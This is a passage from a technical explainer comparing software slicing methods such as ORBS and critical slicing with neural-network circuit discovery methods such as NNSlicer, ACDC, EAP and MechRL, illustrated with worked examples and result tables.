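An exact method can sometimes remove more if it considers only one particular input. Many image classifiers use neurons that output zero whenever their total input is negative. When a neuron outputs zero, its outgoing connections have no effect, so a dynamic slicer could drop them without changing the result. GPT-2's neurons have a smoother response that is almost never exactly zero, so this would remove very little there.

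### Programs where much depends on much else

Large slices are a common complaint in software too. Binkley, Gold and Harman computed every slice of 43 programs for *An empirical study of static program slice size* (2007). With the most precise of their three slicing algorithms, the average slice contained just under a third of the program. The largest program had 136,000 lines, and a third of it would be about 45,000 lines, too many to read to find one bug.

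Less precise slicers keep some unnecessary statements because of procedure calls. Suppose a program calls a shared procedure `add` in one place to update `total` and in another to increase `i`. A plain dependence graph contains a path that enters `add` from the first call and returns to the second, as if `total` could flow into `i`. No execution can take that path, but Weiser's algorithm keeps the statements along it. Horwitz and colleagues add edges that summarise the effect of each call, so the search can avoid such paths. In the measurements of the 43 programs, ignoring where a procedure was called from made slices 50% larger. Other refinements, such as a better analysis of pointers, had about a tenth as much effect.

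A dependence cluster is a set of statements that all depend on one another, directly or through other statements. Even a perfectly precise slicer has to include the whole cluster in any slice that contains one of its statements. Lines 3 and 5 of the summing program form a small cluster, because the loop test reads the value of `i` that line 5 sets, and line 5 runs only when the test succeeds. Harman, Binkley and colleagues later studied 45 C programs and found that most had clusters covering more than 10% of the code, and some had clusters covering 80% or more.

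Slices of a transformer's computation graph are large because each component receives a sum with a term from every component before it. The graph can't contain a cluster, because within a single pass all its edges run from earlier components to later ones. Programmers can sometimes break up a cluster by reorganising the code, but there is no equally obvious way to reorganise a trained network so that its components take input from fewer of the earlier ones. Researchers can, however, train a network with fewer connections from the start.

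### How NNSlicer measures contribution

Because neural networks are densely connected, Zhang and colleagues changed the definition of a slice to include only the neurons and connections that contribute "significantly (above a predetermined threshold)" to chosen output neurons on chosen inputs. Computing the slice takes three passes.

The profiling pass runs the whole training set through the network and records each neuron's average output. The forward pass runs a chosen input and subtracts each neuron's average from its output y, which gives the deviation Δy. The deviation is positive if the neuron's output for this input is above its average.

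The backward pass starts at the chosen output neuron and works towards the inputs. For a neuron n that is already in the slice, and an input neuron i that feeds it through a connection of weight w, the local contribution is

contribution of i = C × Δy × w × Δx

Here C is the contribution already assigned to n, Δy is the deviation of n, and Δx is the deviation of i. If C is positive, the product is positive when i pushed n in the direction n moved.

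To see this with numbers, take a neuron with C = 1 that computes a weighted sum of four inputs:

| Input | Weight | Average value | Value now | Deviation | Weight × deviation | Local contribution |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 2 | 1 | 3 | 2 | 4 | 18.4 |
| B | −1 | 2 | 1 | −1 | 1 | 4.6 |
| C | 1 | 2 | 1.5 | −0.5 | −0.5 | −2.3 |
| D | 0.5 | 10 | 10.2 | 0.2 | 0.1 | 0.46 |

The neuron's output is 7 on average inputs and 11.6 on this image, a deviation of 4.6, and the last column is 4.6 times the one before it. Input D shows why the averages matter. It supplies 5.1 of the 11.6, nearly half, but it supplies about that much on every image, so it explains almost none of the deviation.

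NNSlicer then drops inputs in order of contribution size, smallest first, as long as the dropped inputs together account for less than a fraction θ (theta) of the neuron's output. With θ = 0.05, dropping D removes 0.1 out of 11.6, which is under 1%. Dropping C as well brings the total to |0.1 − 0.5| = 0.4, or 3.4%. Dropping B too would bring it to 0.6, or 5.2%, so NNSlicer keeps A and B.

NNSlicer keeps only the sign of each remaining input's contribution, so A and B each get +1, although A's contribution is four times as large. Zhang and colleagues discard the size because different operations in a network produce contributions on different scales. A neuron that feeds several neurons in the slice gets a +1 or −1 from each, and the totals carry over to the next step back. When there are several chosen inputs, NNSlicer sums the totals across them, and the slice is everything with a nonzero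 total.

This last step fits poorly with the idea of a slice. If a neuron gets +1 on five images and −1 on five others, its total is zero and it is dropped, although it mattered on all ten. A dynamic slice of a program for ten inputs has to keep every statement that any of them needs. The rule for dropping small contributions has a similar weakness, because contributions of opposite sign can cancel. If B's weighted deviation had been 0.8 instead of 1, D, C and B together would have removed only 0.4, and the rule would have dropped B, even though it alone accounted for 7% of the neuron's output.

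The threshold also applies to one neuron at a time. Keeping each neuron within 5% of its value doesn't guarantee that the network's output stays within 5%, since errors can grow or shrink as they pass through later layers. So θ controls the size of the slice but doesn't measure how closely the slice will match the network.

### What the NNSlicer tests measured

One test used slices to detect adversarial images, which an attacker has altered slightly to make a classifier give the wrong answer. Zhang and colleagues sliced a small classifier on 10,000 normal images from CIFAR-10, a standard set of small images in ten classes, and trained a decision tree to predict an image's class from its slice alone. If the tree and the classifier disagree about a new image, the detector flags it.

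Across 17 kinds of attack, the detector caught every successful adversarial image (a recall of 1.0), and on average 83% of the images it flagged were adversarial (a precision of 0.83). An earlier method, EffectivePath, had the same recall but a precision of 0.67. EffectivePath looks only for neurons with a positive effect and doesn't subtract averages, so it would probably keep an input like D. A detector that used the neurons' raw outputs, without slicing, had a recall of only 0.62.

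The test set paired each adversarial image with the normal image it came from, so it had equal numbers of both. A precision of 0.83 therefore means that the detector wrongly flagged about 20 of every 100 normal images, which would be a nuisance in a system that is seldom attacked. The result shows that slices differ between normal and adversarial images, but not that a slice computes the same thing as the network.

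The pruning test comes closer to that. For each of 210 subsets of the ten classes, Zhang and colleagues scored every connection for its contribution to the classes in the subset and cut the lowest-scoring share in each layer. After they cut 55% of the weights, without retraining, average accuracy on the chosen classes was still around 80%. When they scored connections for all ten classes at once, accuracy held up only while they cut less than about 45%. The networks pruned for a subset also did much worse on the classes outside it, so the scores depend on the criterion, as they should.

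They also tried the reverse, hiding the half of the parameters that scored highest for some classes and letting an attacker retrain the network to recover them. Even with 50,000 training images, the attacker got under 10% accuracy on those classes. When other rules chose which half to hide, the attacker got more than 30%. This is decent evidence that NNSlicer finds weights the chosen classes need. But the pruned network gets one answer in five wrong, and it still has 45% of its weights, a larger share than the average static slice keeps of a program.

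Speed could be a problem for larger networks. Computing a slice for one image took about 4 seconds on a network with 43,000 parameters, 39 seconds on one with 300,000, and 553 seconds on one with 11 million. Processing images in batches reduced the last figure to about 45 seconds per image. GPT-2 small has more than ten times as many parameters as the largest of these networks. NNSlicer also has no rule for attention, where the network multiplies activations by one another instead of by fixed weights. Zhang and colleagues expected such rules to be easy to add.

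### Degrees of dependence in software

Software researchers have introduced degrees of dependence for programs as well as networks, partly because static analysis can't detect every dependence. If a program writes the word "Linux" to a file and later reads the file back into another variable, a static slicer generally can't detect that the second variable depends on the first. Running the program with a different word reveals the dependence, because the second variable changes too.

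*Observation-based Approximate Dependency Modeling and Its Use for Program Slicing* (Lee, Binkley and colleagues, 2021) builds on this with a method called MOAD. MOAD deletes one or two statements from each of many copies of a program, runs all the copies, and records which variables still take the same sequence of values. It then uses these records to estimate how likely each variable is to depend on each statement.

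Deleting statements in pairs helps with code like this:

```
1  foo = Foo()
2  foo.bar = 2
3  answer = 42
```

If only line 1 is deleted, the program fails to compile because line 2 refers to `foo`, so `answer` gets no value and seems to depend on line 1. If lines 1 and 2 are both deleted, `answer` is still 42. Lee and colleagues tried three rules for turning such observations into a slice. Under the simplest, one success like this is enough to leave line 1 out of the slice. The other two were graded, one using logistic regression and the other estimating how often deleting a statement changes the variable.

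Although degrees of dependence were part of the idea behind MOAD, a simple yes-or-no rule gave its smallest slices on ten programs of 46 to 508 lines. These slices were 12% larger than those of ORBS, a slicer that keeps deleting lines and rerunning the program, but MOAD needed only 18.6% as many runs. Using fewer runs has a drawback, because statements that can each be deleted safely can't always be deleted together. If a program sets `x = 5` twice in a row, a slicer can delete either line but not both.

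*Causal Program Dependence Analysis* (Lee, Binkley and colleagues, 2021) overwrites values instead of deleting code. It replaces a number with a random one from a similar range, or flips a true to a false, and checks which other values change. The strength of a dependence is the probability that a change in one place causes a change in another. The method also separates a value's total effect from its direct effect, which excludes any effect that passes through other parts of the program.

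Suppose a program reads a whole number `n` and then computes `double = 2*n` and `even = (n is even)`. A dependence graph has the same kind of edge from `n` to both. Overwriting `n` with random numbers would change `double` almost every time but `even` only about half the time, so the strengths of the two dependences are about 1 and 0.5. Lee and colleagues used such strengths to rank program elements by how likely they were to contain a bug. On a standard set of test programs, their method put 166% more of the faulty elements at the top of the ranking than a common method based on which code the failing tests execute.

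Lee and colleagues' method closely resembles ablation, since both overwrite a value and observe what happens downstream. But it counts how often a later value changes, while ablation measures by how much. In a dense network, overwriting one neuron changes nearly every later value nearly every time, so almost every strength would be close to 1, and the measure would be no more selective than a static slicer. NNSlicer therefore has to use the size of the effect.

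### Networks with few connections

If static slicing is useless on networks because of their dense wiring, the problem should disappear in a network whose connection weights are mostly exactly zero. Researchers can test this on two kinds of network.

Tracr, a compiler from Google DeepMind, turns a short program into the weights of a transformer. One standard test program takes a list of letters and computes, at each position, the fraction of letters so far that are x. For the list a, x, b, x, the output is 0, 1/2, 1/3, 1/2. In the compiled network, an MLP layer marks each x with a 1 and every other letter with a 0, and an attention head in the next layer averages the marks. Tracr gives each quantity its own part of the residual stream and sets the weight to zero wherever the program needs no connection. Tracing the nonzero weights back from the output therefore finds these two components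 and leaves out the unused ones.

Researchers test circuit discovery methods on compiled networks because the right answer is known in advance. Conmy and colleagues ran ACDC on this network and on another that reverses a list, and it recovered both circuits with zero as the replacement value. Edge Pruning, which optimises the choice of all edges together, also recovered both exactly. Failing this test would be a reason to doubt a method, but passing it is little evidence that the method works on ordinary networks. The compiled networks are tiny, and a static slicer could have passed the same test.

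Trained networks with sparse wiring are more informative. In *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits* (OpenAI, 2025), Gao, Rajaram and colleagues trained transformers on Python code and, after each training step, set all but the largest weights in each matrix to zero. In their sparsest models, about 1 weight in 1,000 remained nonzero.

They then took 20 simple tasks, each a choice between two ways to continue a piece of code, and looked for the smallest circuit that could do each task with a loss of 0.15, which means giving the right continuation a probability of roughly 86%. An edge in these circuits is a single nonzero weight, a much finer unit than the edges between whole heads in the GPT-2 work. The sparse models' circuits were about 16 times smaller than those of dense models that predicted code equally well.

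That is strong evidence that dense wiring accounts for much of the size of ordinary circuits. The wiring may not explain the whole difference, because Gao and colleagues also allowed only about one node in four to be active at a time in the sparse models.

Their clearest example is a circuit with 12 nodes and 9 edges that closes a Python string with the same kind of quotation mark that opened it. An early MLP layer contains one neuron that responds to any opening quotation mark and another that is positive for a double mark and negative for a single one. A later attention head uses the first neuron's signal to find the opening mark, then copies the second neuron's value to the end of the string, where it determines which mark comes next.

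The two neurons and two attention channels at the centre of this circuit have 41 edges to the rest of the model, and the circuit uses 9 of them. A static slicer that follows every edge would also pick up many of the other 32, and then everything behind them. Gao and colleagues were nevertheless optimistic that one could understand this circuit without any task data. They were less hopeful about another circuit, which determines whether a nested list needs one closing bracket or two. Its six channels have 283 edges, and some further parts that they left out of their description have another 1,217.

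A backward search can spread widely even through sparse wiring, because the number of nodes it reaches can multiply at every step. If each node had five incoming edges, six steps back could reach 5⁶ = 15,625 nodes. Tracr's networks avoid this because they contain only what one short program needs. A network trained on code uses the same components for thousands of things, and most of the connections into a neuron serve purposes other than producing the output being traced.

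The bracket circuit also shows that the size of an effect can vary even when the wiring is simple. One attention head averages an "open bracket" signal over all the tokens so far, and a later head compares the average with a threshold. Each bracket in a text of n tokens therefore shifts the average in proportion to 1/n. Gao and colleagues predicted that a very long nested list would dilute the signal until the model closed the list with one bracket instead of two, and the full model did make this mistake. They also caused the opposite error by putting unmatched open brackets in a comment before a flat list. Long lists caused errors in dense models of similar ability as well. A dependence graph would not have predicted these errors, because it has the same edge from a bracket to the output whether the list has five tokens or five hundred.

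The sparse models also did not divide neatly into one circuit per task. In the more complex circuits, Gao and colleagues found concepts spread over several nodes that also did other jobs, though much less than in dense models. *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable* (2026) reports that a substantial fraction of the surviving weights can be explained individually, unlike weights in dense models, but that one weight can take part in many circuits and contribute differently to each.

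For now, sparse training takes too much computation to replace dense models. Gao and colleagues estimate that a sparse model needs 100 to 1,000 times as much computation as a dense one of similar ability, and they do not expect the approach to reach the most capable models. They have also tried training a sparse model alongside an existing dense one, with learned mappings between the two, so that a circuit in the sparse model can help explain the dense one. In an early test, they changed the sparse model's signal for the type of quotation mark and mapped the change to the dense model, which became much more likely to close a double-quoted string with a single quote.

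## Removing parts one after another: ORBS and ACDC

A slicer can predict which statements matter from a dependence graph, or it can test them by deletion. ORBS (observation-based slicing) deletes a statement, runs the program, and checks whether the chosen values change. It is the closest software counterpart to ACDC, the search algorithm from Conmy and colleagues that ablates a network's edges one at a time and reruns the network after each ablation.

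### Deleting lines until nothing more goes

Binkley, Gold and colleagues (2014), in *ORBS*, wanted to slice systems that mix several programming languages, and knew of no tool that could. Their slicer doesn't analyse the code at all. It needs only the compiler and other tools that already build the program, plus some inputs to run it on. Given a variable, a line and a set of inputs, it does the following:

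1. Insert a statement just before the chosen line that writes the variable's value to a file. Build the program, run it on every input, and save the sequence of values. This is the part of the trajectory that the slice must reproduce.
2. Go to the last line of the program, delete it, and try to build what is left. If the build fails, try deleting two neighbouring lines together, then three, up to a maximum window.
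3. Once a build succeeds, run the result. If it gives exactly the saved values, keep the deletion. If not, put the lines back and move up to the next one.
4. After reaching the first line, start again from the end. Stop after a pass that deletes nothing.

The window matters because some lines can only go together:

```
1  if (x < 0) {
2      print x;
3  }
4  y = 42;
```

Suppose the criterion is `y` after line 4 and the maximum window is two lines. On the first pass, ORBS can delete line 2 but not line 1 or line 3 alone, because that would leave an unmatched brace. On the second pass, lines 1 and 3 are adjacent, so ORBS can delete them together, leaving only line 4. Binkley and colleagues found that a maximum window of three lines worked well.

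The result is a dynamic slice for the chosen inputs, and it's correct for them by construction, since ORBS has run it on all of them. (A timeout catches candidates that never halt.)

To test this on real software, Binkley and colleagues sliced bash, the standard Linux command shell, which has about 118,000 lines of source code in eight languages. They chose a variable at one line of a function that converts text to integers, and used bash's own arithmetic tests as the input. The tests reach that line 80,425 times, and the slice had to reproduce the variable's value each time. ORBS could delete lines from two files, one that handles variables and one that parses commands.

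ORBS deleted 9,417 of the 10,804 lines. This took 42,793 compilations, 5,370 executions and almost six hours of processor time on a standard PC. Most candidates didn't compile, so there were far fewer executions than compilations. When Binkley and colleagues required only the first 100 values to match, ORBS deleted another 510 lines.

Six hours is too slow for someone who wants a slice while debugging, but the worst case is far longer. If every pass deleted just one line, the number of attempts would grow with the square of the program's length and could reach about 350 million for these two files. In practice, the work grew roughly in proportion to the number of lines.

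### Ablating edges until the input

ACDC needs a computation graph, a set of prompts, a second set of prompts to supply replacement values, and a threshold τ (tau). Its steps are close to those of ORBS:

1. Run the full network on the prompts and save its output probabilities. Run it on the second set and store the value that every edge carries.
2. Go to the output node. Overwrite the value on one of its incoming edges with the stored one, and run the network again.
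3. If the output has become worse by less than τ, leave the edge ablated. If not, restore it. Do the same for the node's other incoming edges.
4. Move to the next node back and repeat, until every node has had its turn.

Let G be the full network, H the circuit so far, and H′ the same circuit without the edge under test. ACDC removes the edge if

D(G‖H′) − D(G‖H) < τ

where D is the KL divergence from the network's output to the circuit's, averaged over the prompts. For example, if the divergence is already 0.200 and removing an edge raises it to 0.208, the edge goes when τ is 0.01 and stays when τ is 0.005.

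The test is one-sided, so ACDC always removes an edge if doing so lowers the divergence. When a task metric replaces KL divergence, ACDC therefore discards components that hurt performance. The Mary and John circuit contains two heads that do so. Conmy and colleagues never recovered these heads when they used logit difference. With KL divergence, they recovered them only at very small thresholds, along with many heads that the original researchers had not described.

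Each test takes one forward pass over the batch of prompts, so GPT-2 small, with about 32,000 edges, needs at most about 32,000 passes. *MechRL* (Khadka, 2026) reports between 3,401 and 19,940 passes for ACDC runs on ten behaviours of this model. Conmy and colleagues' search for the Mary and John circuit took 8 minutes on one A100 graphics processor, using a coarser graph that didn't separate each head's three kinds of input. Searches that kept more than 10% of the edges sometimes took several hours.

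Their best-known result, from 2023, concerns prompts such as "The war lasted from 1517 to 15", which GPT-2 small completes with a number above 17. Researchers had already found a circuit for this task, called Greater-Than, by hand and sorted its components into five types. Conmy and colleagues ran ACDC on 100 prompts with τ = 0.01585, using the total probability of valid years minus that of invalid ones as the metric. ACDC kept 68 of the 32,000 edges. All 68 were in the hand-made circuit, and they included all five types of component.

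This is good evidence that the search doesn't just pick up irrelevant edges. It's weaker evidence that the search finds every relevant edge, because the hand-made circuit has 262 edges as Conmy and colleagues encoded it. They also warn that circuits found by hand probably include some unnecessary edges and miss some important ones.

### Two searches that run backwards

| | ORBS | ACDC |
|---|---|---|
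| Order of removal | From the last line to the first | From the output to the input |
| Result | A program that compiles and runs | A subgraph that runs among replacement values |
| Passes | Until one deletes nothing | One |
| Test for each removal | Same values as the original program | Divergence rises by less than τ |

Both searches work backwards because a part is easier to remove once everything that uses it has gone. In most languages, a program must declare a variable before using it, or it won't compile. Going backwards, ORBS deletes the uses first and can delete the declaration later in the same pass. Going forwards, it would fail to delete the declaration, then delete the uses, and need another pass to remove the declaration. On a calendar program in Python, Binkley and colleagues needed 484 compilations backwards and 742 forwards for the same criterion, but a Java program for the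 Towers of Hanoi puzzle took 807 backwards and 769 forwards.

In a network, once ACDC has removed every edge out of a head, nothing the head computes can reach the output. ACDC can then remove the edges into the head without testing them, so it can need far fewer passes than there are edges. A search that started at the input would test those edges before showing that the head's output didn't matter.

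### Results that run

ORBS runs every candidate, so its slices are always executable. Korel and Laski required this of dynamic slices too, but many later dynamic slicers only collect the statements linked by dependences during a run, and may omit a declaration that the compiler needs. Someone reading the slice to find a bug may not need that declaration, but without it nobody can run the slice to check that it gives the right values. Binkley and colleagues compared five kinds of slice on a small C program, and neither the static slice nor the dependence-based dynamic slice was executable.

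Like ORBS, ACDC runs each candidate, so it measures how far its final circuit diverges from the network. Estimating each edge's importance without running the circuit would not provide this measurement.

ORBS sometimes has to keep code only to satisfy the compiler. When Binkley and colleagues added a file for matching file names to the bash study, the arithmetic tests never ran any of its code, yet ORBS had to keep 6 of its 1,100 lines because other code referred to them. ACDC has no such constraint, because any subset of edges gives a network that runs, with replacement values standing in for the removed edges. It therefore keeps an edge only if removing it changes the output too much.

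### How small losses add up

ORBS accepts a deletion only if the values are identical to the original's. After 9,417 accepted deletions in bash, the sequence of 80,425 values was therefore still the same as at the start. ACDC instead compares each candidate with the circuit it had a moment before. The full network's divergence from itself is 0, and each removal adds less than τ, so after k removals all we know is that

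D(G‖H) < kτ

This limit can be very loose. Conmy and colleagues report two runs on Docstring, the task about Python documentation, using a small model with 1,377 edges.

| Threshold τ | Edges removed | Limit on divergence (kτ) | Measured divergence |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.005 | 1,119 | 5.6 | 0.33 |
| 0.095 | 1,343 | 127.6 | 1.2 |

The measured divergences are far below the limits, partly because many removals have almost no effect and some reduce the divergence. But they are still 66 times the threshold in the first run and about 13 times the threshold in the second. Choosing τ = 0.005 therefore does not guarantee a circuit whose divergence from the network is within 0.005.

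The total also affects performance on the task. The full model's average logit difference on Docstring is 0.48 in favour of the right name. For the 34-edge circuit from the second run it is −1.7, so on average a wrong name gets a higher logit than the right one. A 37-edge circuit that researchers had proposed by hand does about as badly, with a divergence of 1.1 and a logit difference of −1.6, but they had lacked the software to test it edge by edge.

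Setting τ to zero would prevent the drift, but ACDC would then return the whole network. The full network's KL divergence is 0, and KL divergence can't be negative, so no first removal could lower it. *Skill Path* (2024) describes the same dilemma for a related pruning method, where only a threshold of zero fully guarantees faithfulness, but that threshold leaves too many edges to interpret.

A better remedy is to limit the total loss. *LAWFUL* (Chen, Parker and Arora, 2026) does this for a transformer that predicts radar signals from recordings of human movement. It scores how well the transformer's predictions follow the Doppler law, which relates the frequency of a radar echo to an object's speed. With the target set at 90%, a circuit must keep at least 90% of the full network's score, however many components are removed. The rest of the network must also do badly without the circuit.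 The circuit they found uses half of the components and keeps 91% of the score.

ACDC users can get much of this benefit by running it at several thresholds and checking the final circuits. Khadka used three thresholds and took the smallest circuit whose overall faithfulness was at least 0.9. This rejects a circuit whose faithfulness has fallen too low, though it doesn't control the individual steps.

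Software engineers sometimes need a tolerance as well. *A Comparison of Tree- and Line-Oriented Observational Slicing*, a later paper by Binkley, Gold and colleagues, uses a version of ORBS that can replace equality with a looser matching rule. This version still compares every candidate's output with the original program's, so errors can't build up beyond what the rule allows. The drift in ACDC therefore comes less from having a tolerance than from applying it to each step separately.

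### Why one pass may not be enough

ORBS repeats its passes because one deletion can make another possible, as with the two braces. Removing one edge from a network can also make another removable, but ACDC tests each edge only once.

Tan, Maynard and colleagues (2026), in *Can Graph Learning Learn Circuits?*, work out how the effects of two edges into the same component combine. Let a and b be the changes that removing each edge makes to the component's input. For small changes, the effect of removing both differs from the sum of the separate effects by about

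aᵀQb

where Q is the matrix of second derivatives of the metric with respect to that input. If this term isn't zero, the effect of removing one edge depends on whether the other is still there.

Suppose, for simplicity, that the input is a single number and the divergence equals the square of its total change. Removing edge A changes the input by 0.3, and removing edge B changes it by −0.2. With τ = 0.05, ACDC would proceed like this:

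1. Removing A would raise the divergence from 0 to 0.09, so A stays.
2. Removing B raises it from 0 to 0.04, so B goes.

A second pass would remove A too, because removing it would leave a total change of 0.1 and a divergence of only 0.01. (Here Q is 2, and the extra term is 2 × 0.3 × −0.2 = −0.12, which is the difference between 0.01 and 0.09 + 0.04.) The one-pass circuit is therefore larger and less accurate than it needs to be.

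ORBS repeats its passes until nothing changes, which is safe because its test allows no loss at all. If ACDC were repeated in the same way, each new pass could accept more losses just below τ, so repetition would make sense only with a limit on the total loss.

### Deletion order changes the result

If ACDC had tested B before A in this example, it would have removed both in one pass. ORBS can also return different slices for the same criterion, as a C program from Binkley and colleagues shows. Slightly simplified, it is:

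```
1  a = 0; b = 0; x = -1; y = 0;
2  a = 1;
3  b = 1;
4  x = 5 / (a + b);
5  y = (x > 0) ? 1 : 2;
6  print y
```

The program prints 1. It still prints 1 without line 2 or without line 3, but without both it divides by zero. ORBS works backwards, so it deletes line 3 and then has to keep line 2. A forward version deletes line 2 and keeps line 3. (Critical slicing, which tests each line separately and then deletes all those that passed, removes both and produces a program that crashes.)

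Conmy and colleagues built the same situation into a tiny transformer. Two heads each output 1, and an MLP layer computes 1 − max(0, 1 − x − y) from their outputs x and y. This is a logical OR, since the result is 1 if either head outputs 1 and 0 if neither does. With zero as the replacement value, ACDC removes the edge from whichever head it tests first and keeps the edge from the other. Anyone reading the circuit would conclude that only one head can produce the result, when either can.

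Both of these examples are artificial, but order also matters in practice. Binkley and colleagues used ORBS to slice four bash files, then repeated the process with the files in reverse order. ORBS deleted 19,789 lines instead of 19,758, and two of the four sliced files were slightly different. Conmy and colleagues studied a two-layer transformer that continues repeated text, and got better results when they tested the heads in each layer in increasing order of index, although the index numbers are only labels.

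The order of deletion can also determine whether a slice makes sense to a reader. Binkley and colleagues compared ORBS with a version that deletes whole syntactic units, such as functions or loops, starting with the largest. One of their test programs expects 12 arguments, and one test supplies too few, so the program should stop early. The version that deletes units kept the check that stops the program. ORBS deleted the check and then had to keep a later line that reads the twelfth argument, because that line crashes when the argument is missing, which also stops the program. Both slices are correct, but the first is easier to understand. Across 1,026 slices, the two versions' results differed by fewer than 10 lines in 65% of cases but were the same size in only 9.6%. These differences reflect the choice of units as well as the order.

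For ACDC, the choice of test can make the dependence on order worse. Conmy and colleagues tried a test that scores a circuit higher the closer its logit difference is to the network's, whether above or below. In one run of an early version of ACDC on the Mary and John task, the circuit's logit difference ranged from 1.5 to 5.0, so it could be above or below the network's. When it was above, ACDC discarded helpful edges that it would have kept if the difference had been below, so whether an edge survived depended on when ACDC tested it.

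### Learning which edges to remove next

A program might learn a better order for removing parts than a fixed one. Khadka's MechRL trains a small neural network by reinforcement learning to choose what to cut from GPT-2 small. It starts from the 3,000 edges that a gradient-based method ranks highest. At each step it can cut 1, 3, 10 or 30 edges, cut every remaining edge out of one component, or stop. When it cuts several edges, it chooses them one by one and rescores the rest after each choice, so that it can avoid cutting two edges that only matter together.

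The reward depends on the total loss, not on the loss at each step. With k edges left, faithfulness f and a target t, the score of a circuit is

(1 − k/3000) − 5 × max(0, t − f)

Faithfulness here is 1 minus the circuit's KL divergence divided by the empty circuit's. While faithfulness is above the target, every cut raises the score. Below the target, losing 0.01 of faithfulness lowers the score as much as cutting 150 edges raises it, so the score penalizes accumulated error, which ACDC's test doesn't do.

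Khadka trained one policy on 12 behaviours, which were four variants each of the Mary and John task, Greater-Than and Docstring, and then tried it on seven others. After a short period of extra training on each new behaviour, the comparison with ACDC included these results:

| Behaviour | ACDC: edges | ACDC: forward passes | MechRL: edges | MechRL: forward passes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mary and John | 211 | 11,918 | 1,123 | 2,528 |
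| Greater-Than | 84 | 4,383 | 464 | 2,529 |
| Docstring | 502 | 19,940 | 725 | 2,448 |
| Gendered pronoun | 67 | 4,155 | 390 | 2,422 |
| Simple syllogism | 108 | 7,682 | 290 | 2,446 |

The circuits in the table have a faithfulness of at least 0.9, except MechRL's circuit for Docstring, which reached 0.89. ACDC found the smaller circuit on nine of the ten behaviours. On the tenth, naming a country's capital, ACDC's faithfulness never exceeded 0.72, while MechRL reached 0.89 with 650 edges. MechRL's lower pass count excludes about 600,000 passes for the original training and about 40,000 for the extra training on each new behaviour.

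The policy did learn something that carries over between behaviours. Policies trained from scratch on a single new behaviour ended with circuits 1.3 to 3.3 times as large as the learned policy's, even though their training was more than twice as long as its extra training. Even before the extra training, the learned policy's circuits were at least as faithful as circuits of the same size made of the top-ranked edges on nine of the ten behaviours. But Khadka's comparison doesn't isolate the effect of order, because MechRL searches only 3,000 edges and often cuts many at once. So far, testing edges one at a time in a fixed order gives the smaller circuits.

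## Scoring or optimising all parts at once

ORBS and ACDC test each part in what remains after earlier removals. Testing every part in the intact original would be quicker, because the tests would not depend on one another and could run at the same time. However, parts that can each be removed alone may not all be removable together.

### Testing each line in the full program

DeMillo, Pan and Spafford proposed this approach for programs in 1996 and called it critical slicing. In its simplest form, a critical slicer deletes one line from the program, runs the rest on the chosen inputs, and compares the values of interest with those from the full program. It then restores the line and tests the next one. After testing every line, it discards all the lines whose deletion left those values unchanged.

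Critical slicing takes exactly one test per line. On a 563-line program, Binkley and colleagues needed 563 compilations for each critical slice, while ORBS needed between 1,915 and 2,853.

Critical slicing goes wrong on their C program with the redundant assignments `a = 1` and `b = 1`, which computes `x = 5 / (a + b)` and prints 1 if `x` is positive:

| Deleted | a + b | x | Output |
|---|---|---|---|
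| Nothing | 2 | 2 | 1 |
| `a = 1` | 1 | 5 | 1 |
| `b = 1` | 1 | 5 | 1 |
| Both | 0 | Division by zero | None |

Neither assignment affects the output while the other is present, so both single-line tests are correct, but it is wrong to conclude from them that both lines can be removed together.

Binkley and colleagues computed critical slices for 37 criteria in ten programs, and only 11 were valid. Another 21 did not compile, and five ran but gave the wrong values. Of these two kinds of failure, only wrong values have a counterpart in a network, and they affected five of the 16 slices that compiled.

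The valid slices from critical slicing were also large. For one criterion in a 201-line program, critical slicing left 95 lines, while ORBS left 19. A slicer that tests each line by deleting it alone from the full program never removes lines that can only be deleted together, such as a pair of braces. A slicer that tests lines separately can therefore delete too much or too little.

### Estimating every edge's effect from gradients

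The same procedure for a network would ablate each edge in turn, restoring it before the next, and then build a circuit from the edges whose ablation changed the task metric most. For GPT-2 small, this would take about 32,000 forward passes over each batch of prompts.

Syed, Rager and Conmy (2023), in *Attribution Patching Outperforms Automated Circuit Discovery*, estimate all of these effects from two forward passes and one backward pass. Their method is edge attribution patching (EAP). One forward pass records the value that each edge carries on the original prompt, and the other records its replacement value. The backward pass, the same calculation that developers use to train networks, gives the gradient of the metric, which is how fast the metric would change if a component's input changed slightly. The estimate for an edge is then

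change in metric ≈ (e′ − e) · g

where e is the edge's value on the original prompt, e′ is its replacement value, and g is the gradient at the component the edge leads to. For example, if an edge carries 2.0, its replacement value is 0.5 and the gradient is 0.4, the estimated change is −1.5 × 0.4 = −0.6. EAP ignores the sign, averages over pairs of prompts, and keeps the k edges with the highest scores.

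The estimate would be exact if the metric changed linearly as the edge's value moved from e to e′, but in practice it can be far off. On the small Docstring model, Syed and colleagues compared the estimates with the effects of ablating each edge and found that the estimates accounted for only about a quarter of the variation in the real effects (R² = 0.27). The estimates also tended to be about twice as large as the real effects.

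Even so, EAP matched hand-made circuits better than ACDC did on two of three tasks. *Finding Transformer Circuits with Edge Pruning* (Bhaskar, Wettig and colleagues, 2024) points out that the people who made those circuits also studied one ablation at a time, without considering how ablations interact. A method that ignores interactions too could therefore score well against their circuits, so the result is weaker evidence for EAP than it seems.

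EAP fails where the gradient is zero. This rules out KL divergence as the metric, because the divergence is at its minimum for the full network, so its gradient there is zero and every edge would score 0.

A single component can cause the same problem. Suppose a component's output equals its input from 0 to 1 and stays at 1 for larger inputs. An edge supplies it with 2 on the original prompt and 0 on the replacement prompt. Ablating the edge would lower the output from 1 to 0, but the gradient is zero at an input of 2, so EAP gives the edge a score of 0.

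Hanna, Pezzelle and Belinkov (2024), in *Have Faith in Faithfulness*, address this with integrated gradients. Their version, EAP-IG, runs the network on several blends of the two prompts and averages the gradients:

score = (e′ − e) · (g₁ + g₂ + ... + gₙ) / n

Here gₖ is the gradient on a blend that is k/n of the way from the replacement prompt to the original. The blends mix the vectors that represent the tokens. Hanna and colleagues found that five steps were enough. In the example, if the edge's value changes linearly with k, it takes the values 0.4, 0.8, 1.2, 1.6 and 2.0. The gradient is 1 at the first two points and 0 at the other three, so the average is 0.4 and the score is −2 × 0.4 = −0.8, close to the true effect of −1.

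On six tasks with GPT-2 small, EAP-IG's circuits were at least as faithful as EAP's, and more faithful on many of the tasks. Hanna and colleagues also scored each edge by the exact effect of ablating it, which removes the error in the gradient estimate. The resulting circuits were sometimes more faithful than those from either gradient method. But this method still ablates each edge separately, and they warn that circuits built this way may be less accurate than ACDC's.

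### Separate effects and joint effects

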